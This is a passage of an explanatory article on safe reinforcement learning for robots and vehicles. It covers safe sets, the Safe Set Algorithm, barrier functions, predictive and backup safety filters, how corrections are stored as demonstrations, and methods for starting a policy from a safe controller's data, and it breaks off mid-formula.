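# Learning control policies from a safe controller's demonstrations in reinforcement learning

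## Safe sets, safe controllers and the cost of trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system, such as a robot or a car, by trying actions and repeating those that earn a high score. Control engineers design controllers from a mathematical model of the system, and can prove that some of them will always keep the system within a set of harmless states. Learning from a safe controller's demonstrations combines the two approaches. During training, the safe controller acts or corrects the program's actions, and the training procedure records the controller's action in each state as an example, so the program has less to learn through failures such as crashes.

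### Learning by trial and error

At each time step, the learning program, called the learner, receives a description of the current state (for a car, its position and speed) and chooses an action, such as how hard to brake. Control engineers call the action a control or an input. The environment, which is everything outside the learner, then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. One such step is an interaction. An episode is a series of interactions from a start state to an end, which may be the goal, a collision or a time limit. The policy is the rule the learner uses to choose an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network.

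The goal of training is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return, the sum of future rewards. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on teaching a humanoid robot to climb stairs safely, uses the common form of this sum, in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for a little over a third of its original size.

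Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them, so many algorithms train a second network alongside the policy to predict the return that will follow from a given state, or from a given action in that state. This prediction is called a value estimate. After each interaction, the algorithm adjusts the second network to bring its prediction closer to the reward received plus the prediction for the next state. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher value estimates.

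An on-policy algorithm learns only from interactions that the current policy produced, and discards them after a few updates. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from interactions that another policy produced, such as an earlier version of the learner or a different controller. It stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Off-policy algorithms suit demonstrations because they can learn from a safe controller's interactions. *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments* (Chen and Liu, 2023), the most direct test of the idea, uses an off-policy algorithm called TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient).

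An untrained policy has no information about which actions are bad. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a plain learner explores more or less at random and executes undesired actions many times before it finds the good ones. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) says that reinforcement learning without a model of the system is "data hungry" and has no built-in guarantee of stability or safety. A simulator can be reset after a crash, but on a real machine each interaction takes time and money, and the machine may break before the policy is any good.

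Crashes can also teach a learner to avoid the task altogether. In Chen and Liu's experiment, a vehicle has to cross a field of 50 moving obstacles. The reward is positive at the goal, negative at a collision and zero everywhere else. After repeated collisions, an unaided TD3 learner stopped attempting to cross and stayed at the bottom of the field, where the obstacles could not reach it.

Penalties for crashing do not remove the problem, because the learner has to crash, or come close, before it receives one. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call these "posterior" measures and argue that a robot also needs prior ones, which stop it from entering the bad state. A more refined approach, the constrained Markov decision process, maximises reward while keeping the expected total of safety violations within a budget. Because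 the budget limits only an average, a policy that stays within one crash per hundred episodes can still crash, and it may exceed the budget during training. Ruling out individual crashes requires some prior information about how the system moves.

### The admissible set and the safe set

One example is a car driving straight at a wall on a dry road. Its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. The only constraint is d ≥ 0, so the car may stop with its bumper just touching the wall. The brakes can decelerate the car at a rate of at most a.

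The admissible set contains every state that currently violates no constraint. For the car, that is any state with d ≥ 0, at any speed. This set is too generous because it includes states from which the car cannot avoid a crash. Braking from speed v takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 10 m/s with a = 5 m/s², it needs 2 seconds and 10 metres. If the car is 8 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not yet violated a constraint, but it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even under full braking.

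The safe set contains the admissible states from which some allowed control can keep the system admissible from then on. For the car, these are the states with d ≥ v²/(2a), which means at least 10 metres at 10 m/s and at least 40 metres at 20 m/s. The required distance grows with the square of the speed, so no fixed-distance rule reproduces the safe set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a constraint set from a safe set, and requires that from every state in the safe set some control signal keeps the system inside that set for the whole time horizon. A set with this property over an unlimited horizon is control-invariant. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the gap between the two sets as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action can look harmless and still lead to a state from which failure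 is unavoidable.

One can check whether a set is control-invariant by examining only its boundary, using a 1942 theorem of Nagumo's in the version for controlled systems that Wang and colleagues use. At each boundary point, some allowed control must move the state along the boundary or inwards. For the car, let h = d − v²/(2a), which is zero on the boundary. If the car brakes at rate u, then h changes at the rate −v(1 − u/a). Full braking, u = a, makes this rate zero, so the state moves along the boundary until the car stops. Gentler braking makes the rate negative, and the state leaves the set. The set is therefore control-invariant, and full braking is the only safe action for a moving car whose state is on the boundary.

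Smaller control-invariant sets also exist. An engineer who wants to brake at no more than 3 m/s² could use d ≥ v²/6, which requires nearly 17 metres at 10 m/s. This is safe but stricter than necessary. The largest set gives the learner the most room. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes it by working out, for each state, how far from failure the best possible control could keep the system. The usual implementation divides the state space into a grid, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues can still do it for a simplified race car with five state variables, but the grid for a humanoid robot would be too large to compute.

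A safe controller is one that engineers build from a model to keep the system in the safe set. It often runs as a safety filter, which passes the learner's proposed action if it judges the action safe and otherwise executes a changed or replacement action, called the correction. Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and an intervention rule. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two intervention rules, and the difference affects what the learner can copy. Under action replacement, the filter swaps a rejected action for one that may be unrelated to it. Under action projection, it picks the safe action closest to the one proposed. Under both rules, the monitor may reject some harmless actions but must never pass a harmful one, a requirement it meets only if its model covers everything the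 real system can do.

### The Safe Set Algorithm

Liu and Tomizuka introduced the Safe Set Algorithm in 2014 for robots that work near people, and Chen and Liu use it as their safe controller. The algorithm assigns each state a number, the safety index φ. It does not constrain the learner while φ is negative, but it requires φ to decrease when φ is zero or higher.

The obvious index is φ₀ = d_min² − d², where d is now the distance to the nearest obstacle and d_min is the distance the robot must keep. It is positive exactly when the robot is too close. The same states would be marked out without the squares, but *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm* (2022) uses them to change how steeply the index varies at the boundary. Like the admissible set, φ₀ does not account for speed. Worse, its rate of change is −2d·ḋ, where ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes,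 and this robot is controlled through acceleration. Acceleration takes a moment to affect ḋ, so no control can immediately alter the rate of change of φ₀.

Chen and Liu therefore use

φ = d_min² − d² − k·ḋ,

with a positive constant k. When the robot closes in on an obstacle, ḋ is negative and the last term raises the index, so a fast approach sets off the controller earlier than a slow one. The rate of change is now φ̇ = −2d·ḋ − k·d̈, and d̈ does contain the acceleration. *SERoCS* (2018), an account of a system for robots that share a workspace with people, lists what any safety index has to satisfy: it must have a time derivative everywhere, the robot's input must always affect that derivative, and pushing the index down whenever φ ≥ 0 must be enough to make the unsafe states unreachable.

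The algorithm then imposes the condition

φ̇ ≤ −η·φ whenever φ ≥ 0,

where η is a positive constant that sets how fast the index must fall. For motion of the kind Chen and Liu study, φ̇ splits into a part that depends only on the current state, L_f φ, and a part proportional to the control u, written L_g φ·u. Given the learner's proposed control u^r, the algorithm solves

minimise ‖u − u^r‖² subject to L_f φ_i + L_g φ_i·u ≤ −η·φ_i

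for every obstacle i whose index is positive, together with the robot's limits on speed and acceleration. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In the plane of possible accelerations each obstacle draws a straight line and forbids everything on one side of it, and the program finds the permitted point nearest to the learner's proposal.

As an example with values chosen for easy arithmetic, let d_min = 2 m, k = 8 and η = 2, and suppose the robot is heading straight for a stationary obstacle 5 m away.

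- At 2 m/s, φ = 4 − 25 + 16 = −5. The algorithm does nothing.
- At 3 m/s, φ = 4 − 25 + 24 = 3, so φ̇ must be at most −6. Since φ̇ = 30 − 8·d̈, the robot has to brake at 4.5 m/s² or more. If the policy proposes 5, its action passes unchanged. If it proposes 1, the correction is 4.5.

If the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s², the second case has no solution, and this is where the guarantee gets delicate. Zhao and colleagues restate the original result: with unlimited control, a suitably built index always leaves some control that stops φ from rising above zero, and the system then never leaves the set where both φ ≤ 0 and φ₀ ≤ 0. Real actuators have limits. For a slightly more general index, φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ, Zhao and colleagues derive a rule for choosing the constants so that a safe control always exists for robots moving in a plane:

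n·(σ + d_min^n + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ |a_min| / v_max.

Here v_max is the highest speed relative to the obstacle and |a_min| the strongest braking. With n = 1 the rule is easy to read: k must be at least v_max/|a_min|, the time the robot needs to stop from top speed. For a car with a top speed of 10 m/s and brakes of 5 m/s² that means k = 2 seconds, and with σ and d_min close to zero the controller steps in at 20 metres when the car is going flat out, twice the distance it really needs. A simple formula costs some room. With n = 2, the power in Chen and Liu's index, the robot in the worked numbers would need brakes of about 4 m/s² if 3 m/s were its top speed and σ negligible. (The rule sets η to zero, so that the index need only stop rising. The demand for 4.5 came from making it fall.)

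The proof behind this rule assumes that the controller acts almost continuously and that at most one obstacle is critical at a time. Zhao and colleagues treat longer time steps separately. The second assumption fails in Chen and Liu's crowded field, where several obstacles can close in from different sides and together rule out every available acceleration. Chen and Liu attribute the kind of collision that remained in their tests to such encirclements.

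The term "safe set" can be misleading, because Chen and Liu, like Zhao and colleagues, use it for the admissible set, which is all states with φ₀ ≤ 0. Their controller is meant to keep a smaller set invariant, in which φ ≤ 0 as well.

Chen and Liu give the algorithm the exact equations of the vehicle's motion and the correct positions and velocities of the obstacles, but not their accelerations. Zhao and colleagues' version does not need the equations. It uses a simulator to test controls in several directions around the one the learner proposes, and gradually locates the border between those that lower the index enough and those that do not.

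Neither version contains any information about the task, so the nearest safe control may well push the vehicle back the way it came. Chen and Liu reduce this problem by changing how the program measures "nearest". They predict where all approaching obstacles will be over the next few steps, including those whose index is still negative, and weight the distance so that corrections favour a direction predicted to stay clear for longer. This improves the detours, but the learner must still find the goal.

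### Barrier functions, predictive filters and backup controllers

A control barrier function is similar to a safety index with the sign reversed. It is a function h that is zero or more on the set the system should stay in. The filter picks the control nearest to the proposed one that satisfies ḣ ≥ −γ(h), where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0, so h may fall, but only more and more slowly as it nears zero. For the car, take h = d − v²/(2a) and γ(h) = 0.5·h. At 20 metres and 10 m/s, h is still 10 metres, but the filter already requires braking at 2.5 m/s². Wei and Liu (2019) compare the two methods in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* and find that the barrier filter typically intervenes more often and more gently, while the Safe Set Algorithm intervenes later and harder. The barrier filter needs a model of the motion, preferably one in which the control enters linearly,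 since the problem is then again a quadratic program. Above all, it needs a valid h. The central theorem in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) guarantees that a system that starts in the set stays there under any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition, but it assumes that some control can always satisfy it. The distance d alone would not be a valid h for the car, because braking has no immediate effect on ḋ, and Wang and colleagues warn that limits on the control make valid functions harder to design.

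A predictive safety filter plans online, using an idea from model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead with a model and carries out only the first. At each step the filter searches for a sequence of controls that starts as close as possible to the learner's proposal, respects every constraint and ends in a terminal safe set, a region where a known simple controller can keep the system indefinitely. For the car, this could be standing still short of the wall. If no new plan exists, the filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) falls back on the plan it found earlier. The terminal set can be small, which avoids the difficulty of describing the whole safe set. But the filter needs a model that is accurate over the full horizon, a horizon long enough to reach the terminal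 set, and enough computing power to solve the planning problem at every step. From 10 m/s the car needs 2 seconds to stop, so a one-second plan would never qualify, however distant the wall. The simplest guarantee assumes a perfect model, while robust versions tighten the constraints to leave room for errors of known size or probability. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out that even minor deviations from the assumptions can make the filter fail, and they add a second planning problem that always has a solution and leads the system back to states where the filter works.

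A filter that switches to a backup controller is cruder and often easier to build. The engineer supplies one backup policy, such as "brake fully", and a terminal set that this policy never leaves once inside. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the approach. In the variant called model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the learner's policy for one control interval and the backup policy after that. If the simulated run breaks no constraint and ends in the terminal set, the learner keeps control; otherwise the backup takes over at once. With intervals of 0.1 seconds, a car coasting at 10 m/s passes the check at 11 metres from the wall and fails it at 10.5. The method needs a simulator but no barrier function or optimisation. Its guarantee assumes that the simulation matches reality, that the terminal set is invariant and that the car starts somewhere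 the backup can rescue it. If the car could steer and the learner's policy were about to swerve safely round the wall, a filter whose backup can only brake straight ahead would still intervene, because it checks whether the backup can rescue the car, not whether the swerve would succeed. A variant called gatekeeper also tries plans that switch to the backup later, so it can allow the swerve if braking afterwards would be safe.

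## What a safe controller's demonstration contains

A demonstration is a recorded state together with the action the safe controller took there. Researchers collect such records in three ways:

- The safe controller drives a whole run, from the start state to the end of the episode.
- The learner drives, and the safe controller supplies a single correction whenever it rejects the learner's action.
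- The training procedure keeps past runs that ended safely and treats the states along them as a sample of the safe set.

### Whole runs and single corrections

To demonstrate a complete run, a safe controller must also be able to do the task, though it may do it badly. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) points out that a race car can always get a usable first lap from a controller that follows a path at very low speed. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations* (SAVED; Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) accepts runs from a simple hand-tuned feedback controller or from a person steering the robot imprecisely, as long as the runs break no constraint. A slow lap shows a complete route around the track, but not how to drive fast or recover from a skid, since the slow car never skids.

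The Safe Set Algorithm cannot drive a whole run by itself, because it has no goal and can only modify a control that comes from another source. Chen and Liu therefore use its corrections as demonstrations. They run the algorithm as a separate module, so the training program can check at each step whether the vehicle executed the learner's action or the algorithm's. The program stores the learner's transitions in one buffer and the corrected ones in another, and each policy update draws from both in a fixed ratio. Nobody has to prepare the demonstrations in advance, and they come from states that the current learner reaches.

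The safe controller makes no corrections while the safety index is negative, so it provides no demonstrations then. In the earlier example, the robot has to brake at 4.5 m/s² or more. If the learner proposes 1 m/s², the robot brakes at 4.5 instead, and the program stores that action as a demonstration. If the learner proposes 5 m/s², the robot executes it and the record shows that it was acceptable, but the action came from the learner, not the controller. Corrections therefore come only from states near danger in which the learner chose wrongly, and they become rarer as the learner improves.

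### What the program stores after a correction

After a correction, two actions could be recorded, the one the learner proposed and the one the system executed. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording the step, called learning tuples. All four contain the state before the step and the state that actually followed it. The table shows the four tuples for the robot that proposed braking at 1 m/s² and had to brake at 4.5 m/s², where r is the reward it received and p is a penalty.

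| Learning tuple | Stored action | Stored reward | Contains a demonstration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 (proposed) | r | No |
| Adaption penalty | 1 (proposed) | r − p | No |
| Safe action | 4.5 (executed) | r | Yes |
| Both | 1 in one record, 4.5 in another | r − p for 1, r for 4.5 | Yes, in the second record |

The naive tuple is what a learner gets when engineers hide the filter inside the environment. The learner proposes 1 but records the result of 4.5 as the result of 1. Chen and Liu call this a mismatch that introduces errors into the training data. Although the tuple is wrong about the robot alone, it correctly describes the robot and filter together, which may be all a learner needs if it will always run behind the filter. Krasowski and colleagues cite a finding by Gros and colleagues that Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, works with the naive tuple unchanged.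 However, every proposal below 4.5 leads to the same braking and the same outcome, so the learner can't learn from these data to prefer 4 to 0.

A penalty does give the learner a reason to change its action. In one variant, Chen and Liu subtract the squared distance between the two actions from the reward, a penalty of 3.5² = 12.25 in this example. The learner finds out how far its action was from the safe one, but not in which direction. For a vehicle that can accelerate along two axes, a penalty of 4 fits a correction of size 2 in any direction, and the learner has to find the right one by trial and error. A constant penalty shows only that a correction took place. Chen and Liu conclude that learning safe control this way was too hard for their learner, although the penalty tuple did best in Krasowski and colleagues' simpler benchmarks.

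The safe action tuple records the action the robot took and correctly describes the robot's dynamics without the filter. However, it contains nothing about the action that the filter rejected. The robot never brakes at 1 in that state, so the learner can only guess the value of doing so from other records. If the guess is too high, the learner will keep proposing 1. Storing the penalised record as well fills this gap, but that record is physically inaccurate because it pairs braking at 1 with the next state that braking at 4.5 produced.

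An off-policy algorithm such as TD3 can use the safe action tuple directly, because it can learn from actions that its own policy did not choose. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm, instead collects a batch of actions from its current policy, then makes those that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. It measures each change by the ratio of the action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that collected the batch. This only works if actions appear in the batch about as often as that policy would choose them.

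Suppose the policy picks its braking at random around a mean of 1 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5. It would almost never pick 4.5, which is seven standard deviations from the mean. Yet the filter turns nearly every proposal in that state into 4.5, so with the safe action tuple, nearly every record there contains an action the policy was very unlikely to choose. The ratio for such an action is also extremely sensitive to changes in the policy. If an update moves the mean from 1 to 1.1, the ratio rises by 8% for an ordinary action such as 1.25 but roughly quadruples for 4.5. PPO commonly stops reinforcing a good action once its ratio has risen by 20%. For 4.5, this happens after the mean has moved by only about 0.013, so the correction hardly shifts the policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise using the safe action tuple only with off-policy algorithms.

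### When one state has several right answers

The simplest way to learn from corrections is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to output the demonstrator's action for each state. This assumes that the action depends only on the state. But a filter that picks the safe action nearest to the learner's proposal can choose different actions in the same state, because the proposal can vary.

Suppose the action has two components and the filter requires the first to be at least 0.5. While exploring, the learner visits the same state twice and proposes (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The program stores the nearest safe actions, (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2). A network trained on these to minimise squared error can give only one output for the state. For the second component it minimises (y − 2)² + (y + 2)², which gives y = 0, so it learns (0.5, 0). This action is safe, but it matches neither stored action.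 The network keeps the filter's 0.5 but averages out the learner's 2 and −2, so if those were two ways round something, it takes neither.

The average is safe here because the allowed actions form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The actions that satisfy the Safe Set Algorithm's linear constraints also form a convex set, so an average of safe actions from the same state satisfies all the constraints.

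Other problems lack the property. If a vehicle has to pass an obstacle straight ahead at a fixed speed, the safe steering values may be −1 and below (left) or 1 and above (right). A filter would change a proposal of −0.2 to −1 and one of 0.2 to 1. The average of the two filtered values is 0, which steers the vehicle into the obstacle.

The same thing can happen in Chen and Liu's set-up, despite its straight-line constraints, because the learner has less information than the filter. The learner's input describes only the vehicle and the closest obstacle, while the filter imposes a constraint for every obstacle whose index is positive. Suppose the closest obstacle is in the same place in two episodes, but a second obstacle is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The filter pushes the vehicle right in the first episode and left in the second. The learner's input is the same in both,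 and the average of the two corrections breaks the second obstacle's constraint each time. Chen and Liu train TD3 on the corrections instead of cloning them, so their learner scores each action separately, but its score for steering right still mixes episodes in which that was safe with episodes in which it was not.

Replacing rejected actions with those of a fixed fallback controller avoids part of the problem, because the fallback's action depends only on the state. Krasowski and colleagues also describe a version that draws the replacement at random from all the safe actions. A network cloned from that version would learn to act roughly in the middle of the safe range, whatever the task. Projection is biased too, because its corrections lie on the edge of the safe range and so always show the least braking that the filter will accept. Krasowski and colleagues observed that a few such corrections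 in a row often left very few safe actions for the next step.

Engineers can also give the network the proposed action as an additional input. This removes the conflicting answers for a single state, but the network then learns to imitate the filter and still needs a policy to propose actions. Krasowski and colleagues describe a related design by Cheng and colleagues, in which a network approximates the filter's correction and the program adds this approximation to the action before the filter solves its optimisation problem.

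### Whether a correction shows how to do the task

When a car drives at a wall, every correction brakes the car, gently or hard. A clone trained only on these corrections would learn to stop but not to drive anywhere, so it would be safe but useless. Krasowski and colleagues similarly warn that overly strict filters may leave the learner with only trivially safe actions, such as standing at the side of the road forever.

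A correction can still carry some information about the task. Part of it comes from the learner's proposal, as with the 2 in (0.5, 2), but that part only repeats what the learner already did. Part may come from how the filter measures distance. In one of Chen and Liu's test runs, the standard algorithm and their adapted version, which favours directions predicted to stay clear, met the same dangerous obstacle. The standard algorithm pushed the vehicle down and back to the start, while the adapted one pushed it up, and the vehicle went on to reach the goal. But the adapted version did not choose that direction because of the goal, and in another layout it could just as well have sent the vehicle back.

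The rest comes from the reward stored with the correction. In Chen and Liu's task, this reward is zero in mid-field, so a single correction there gives no information about progress. These corrections demonstrate avoidance. The learner has to use its own attempts to work out how to cross, and the filter lets those attempts last longer.

### Past runs as a sample of the safe set

Stored runs can be useful even if no network ever copies their actions. Rosolia and Borrelli consider a system that repeats the same task from the same start state. After each run that reaches the goal without breaking a constraint, their method adds all the states along the way to a collection called the sampled safe set. If M_j is the set of successful runs up to run j, and x_t^i is the state at time t of run i, then

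SS_j = { x_t^i : i in M_j, t = 0, 1, 2, … }.

These states are known to be safe without further computation, because each was followed by a series of controls that kept the system within its constraints and took it to the goal, where it can rest. If the system is deterministic, the same controls will work again from the same state. *Task Decomposition for Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control* (2019) stores the controls along with the states, so every state in the collection has a recorded sequence of controls that leads safely to the goal.

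If a car travelling at 10 m/s starts braking gently 17 metres from a wall and stops in time, the run shows that 17 metres is enough at that speed. It doesn't show whether 12 metres is enough, although it would be with full braking. The sampled set starts small and grows with each successful run.

Rosolia and Borrelli use the set of stored states as the terminal set of a predictive controller, which may plan any admissible route that ends in one of them. The controller adds the cost of the route to the recorded cost of finishing from its end state, and picks the route with the lowest total cost. Assuming an exact model, they prove that a plan always exists and that no run costs more than the one before. The controller can therefore improve on a slow first lap while keeping a route back to the stored states.

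It is harder to tell whether the states between the stored ones are safe. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) shows that for linear systems with convex constraints, every weighted average of stored states is also safe. In such a system, averaging the controls of two runs also averages their states, and the result is another valid run. This argument fails when there is an obstacle, as it did for averaged actions. If one run passed the obstacle on the left and another on the right, some of the states between them are inside the obstacle and others are just short of it at full speed.

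*SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses the region spanned by all such averages for nonlinear systems with random disturbances. It suggests building the first set from safe human demonstrations or from safe controllers that perform poorly. Its planner penalizes entering inadmissible states, including those inside the obstacle. But a state just in front of the obstacle is still admissible, and may lie in the region even if the vehicle can no longer avoid a crash.

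Thananjeyan and colleagues fill the gaps between stored states by counting any state within a chosen distance of a stored one as safe. Their robot has to learn a model of its own motion as it operates, so the planner simulates each plan several times with that model. It discards the plan if any simulation ends outside the safe region, or if too many of them break a constraint. The method also drops old states from which the current policy may no longer be able to finish the task. The first demonstrations provide starting data for the motion model, the value estimate and the safe region, but the method does not clone the demonstrator. The distance is chosen by judgement and does not guarantee that nearby states are safe. For example, a car that can only just brake in time from one position may be unable to do so from half a metre further on.

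*Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) needs only the states that an expert visits, which could be taken from video. Strictly speaking, a record without actions is not a demonstration. The method collects these states into a support set, and an emergency stop ends the learner's episode, with no further reward, as soon as the learner leaves that set. The learner then has far fewer states to explore.

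If the set contains every state that the expert might visit, the best policy within it earns at least as much as the expert. This is because the expert never triggers the stop, so its own policy is still available and still earns the same. If the set leaves some of those states out, Ainsworth and colleagues bound the loss by

J(expert) − J(best remaining policy) ≤ H · Σ h(s),

where J is the expected total reward, H is the number of steps in an episode, h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s at least once, and the sum runs over the states left out. The reward per step is between 0 and 1. With 100 steps and probabilities that add up to 0.02, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

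These results concern reward and do not show that the support set is safe. In their experiments with continuous states, Ainsworth and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each state variable and allowed every combination of values within those ranges. If the demonstration were a car starting 20 metres from a wall at 10 m/s and braking to a stop in front of it, the set would include being 5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, where a crash is certain. The method also ends the episode only after the learner has left the set. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real car would keep moving. The expert was the best of several policies that they had first trained without any stops, so the experiments do not show where a first demonstrator would come from.

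Ainsworth and colleagues also point out that a learner can sit in the start state for the whole episode without triggering the stop, much like the vehicle that stayed at the bottom of the field. This is possible because the expert begins each run in that state, which puts it in the support set. They propose using a separate set for each time step, which would stop the learner once the expert would have moved on but needs H times as much memory. Alternatively, the rule could stop the learner when it has visited a state more often than the expert did. They left testing both ideas to later work.

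### Learning a safety condition from demonstrations

Safe runs can also serve to construct a filter. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, start from recorded states and actions and an exact model of the motion, and compare their approach to Rosolia and Borrelli's use of past states. They train a barrier function h to meet three requirements:

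- h is positive, by some margin, at every demonstrated state.
- h is negative, by some margin, at points in a thin layer around the demonstrated region.
- At each demonstrated state, the recorded action keeps h from falling faster than the barrier condition allows.

Robey and colleagues label the thin layer unsafe, although nobody has seen a failure there, so that h cannot mark states beyond the data as safe. If the samples are dense enough and h does not change too steeply between them, they can prove that the learned h is valid everywhere in the region it marks as safe.

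In one test, two simulated aircraft have to avoid each other, and a controller with a known barrier function supplies the demonstrations. The function learned from them gives a range of allowed actions for each state, rather than a single action as a policy would. For example, it might require a car to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, which a car that is parking and a car that is about to turn could both do. Another controller still has to choose an action within the range.

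An exact model is a strong requirement. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) relax it by using models whose errors have known bounds, both for the motion and for estimating the state from sensor readings. They tested the method on camera images in a driving simulator. This method, too, produces a condition on actions for a filter to enforce.

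By contrast, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) does learn a policy for the task. The learner receives the task reward and safe runs, but no list of constraints and no model. A classifier estimates how likely a state is to belong among the demonstrated ones. If a state seems not to belong, the algorithm finds the most similar demonstrated state and discourages any value estimate higher than that state's, so that a large reward is less likely to lead the learner into unfamiliar states. Safety here means resemblance to the demonstrations, so the learner treats a harmless state that the expert never visited the same way as a dangerous one.

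## Ways to start a policy from the demonstrations

A training program can teach the policy to imitate the demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins, or mix the demonstrations into the training data during it. If the demonstrator is available during training, the program can also compare the policy's actions with the demonstrator's, or let the demonstrator take control part of the time.

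Starting a policy from demonstrations is an older idea than deep learning. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes how Smart and Kaelbling (2002) had a fixed controller choose the actions and used the resulting data to train the learner's value estimate. Two methods from 2017 use demonstrations to train neural networks. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) lists DQfD (Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations), by Hester and colleagues, among several methods that add a weighted imitation objective to the reward objective. DDPGfD (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient from Demonstrations), by Vecerik and colleagues, puts the demonstrations in the replay buffer.

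The main methods differ in what they need from the demonstrator and in how its influence ends.

| Method | What the demonstrator must supply | How its influence ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Recorded runs of the whole task | Further training overwrites the copied policy |
| Two buffers | A correction whenever the learner's action is unsafe | New corrections become rarer, but their share of the training data stays fixed |
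| Imitation term | An action, or the probability of an action, in the states the learner reaches | The program lowers the weight of the term |
| Jump start | Control that takes the system part of the way to the goal | The learner takes over earlier in the episode |
| Guardian | Good control from any state, and a rule for taking over | The learner triggers fewer takeovers |

### Cloning the demonstrator first

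The simplest method has three steps:

1. Record the states s and the demonstrator's actions a* over complete runs.
2. Adjust the weights θ of the policy network π_θ to minimise the average of ‖π_θ(s) − a*‖² over the records.
3. Continue with reinforcement learning from these weights.

The demonstrator has to be able to do the task, so a filter's corrections alone are not enough.

The third step often goes wrong if the algorithm relies on a value estimate. Cloning produces a policy but no value network, so the value network starts with random weights. Suppose the clone correctly brakes at 4.5 m/s², but the untrained value network predicts a slightly higher return for braking at 3 m/s². The next update moves the policy towards 3, although no experience supports the change. Uchendu and colleagues showed this effect with a medium-skill policy trained by reinforcement learning rather than cloning.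 Performance fell when they kept the policy but replaced its value network with an untrained one. They add that a value network needs both good and bad data to start well, and a careful demonstrator provides only good data. Cloning works better as a start for algorithms that adjust the policy directly from the returns it receives.

Keeping an old value network can also make it harder to adapt to a new task. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues pre-trained two learners to move around safely without a goal, then gave them a navigation task. The pre-training did not make either learner safer in the new task. The one that kept its old value estimate of the reward had obvious difficulty adapting, because that estimate had been learned for a different reward.

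Yang, Rosca and colleagues also point out that a policy initialized as a copy of the demonstrator may never explore if the demonstrator chooses almost the same action every time. They add that pre-training does not ensure that the learner satisfies its constraints in every later episode.

Control engineers still use cloning, often with a model predictive controller (MPC) as the demonstrator. Schoellig and colleagues list this approach as approximate MPC. The controller generates pairs of states and actions, and a network learns to reproduce its decisions. The network can satisfy the constraints despite its copying errors if the engineers leave a margin for them or project its output onto the allowed controls.

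### Two buffers and a fixed ratio

Chen and Liu do not pre-train their learner. Its actions pass through a filter from the start, and TD3 trains the learner on batches that mix samples from its own buffer and the demonstration buffer in a fixed ratio.

TD3 keeps two value networks, Q₁ and Q₂. For a stored transition from state s to state s′ with action a and reward r, it computes the target

y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

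where a′ is roughly the action the policy would take in s′. It adjusts both networks to reduce (Q(s, a) − y)², and then shifts the policy towards actions with a higher predicted value. Nothing in these updates rewards similarity to a correction. A correction changes the policy only if the value networks learn that it led to a better return than the alternatives.

The fixed ratio matters because corrections are a small part of all interactions. Suppose the learner's buffer holds 100,000 transitions and the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 corrections. If a quarter of each batch of 256 comes from demonstrations, the program draws 64 corrections and 192 other transitions, so it uses each correction about 17 times as often as each other transition. Late in training, when new corrections are rare, the program still samples old ones from states the learner may no longer visit. Chen and Liu do not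 report the ratio they used.

Demonstrations of complete runs can also go into a replay buffer, though the results vary. Uchendu and colleagues tried this with QT-Opt, a value-based algorithm for robot grasping, in a simulated task where a robot had to lift any object from a table. QT-Opt never learned to grasp with 20 successful demonstrations in the buffer, but it succeeded in 92% of attempts with 200. When the robot had to pick out one particular object, its success rate ranged from 15% to 44% and did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations.

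### An imitation term that fades

The program can also pull the policy towards the demonstrator directly. The policy's loss then has two parts,

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + w · mean ‖π_θ(s) − a*‖²,

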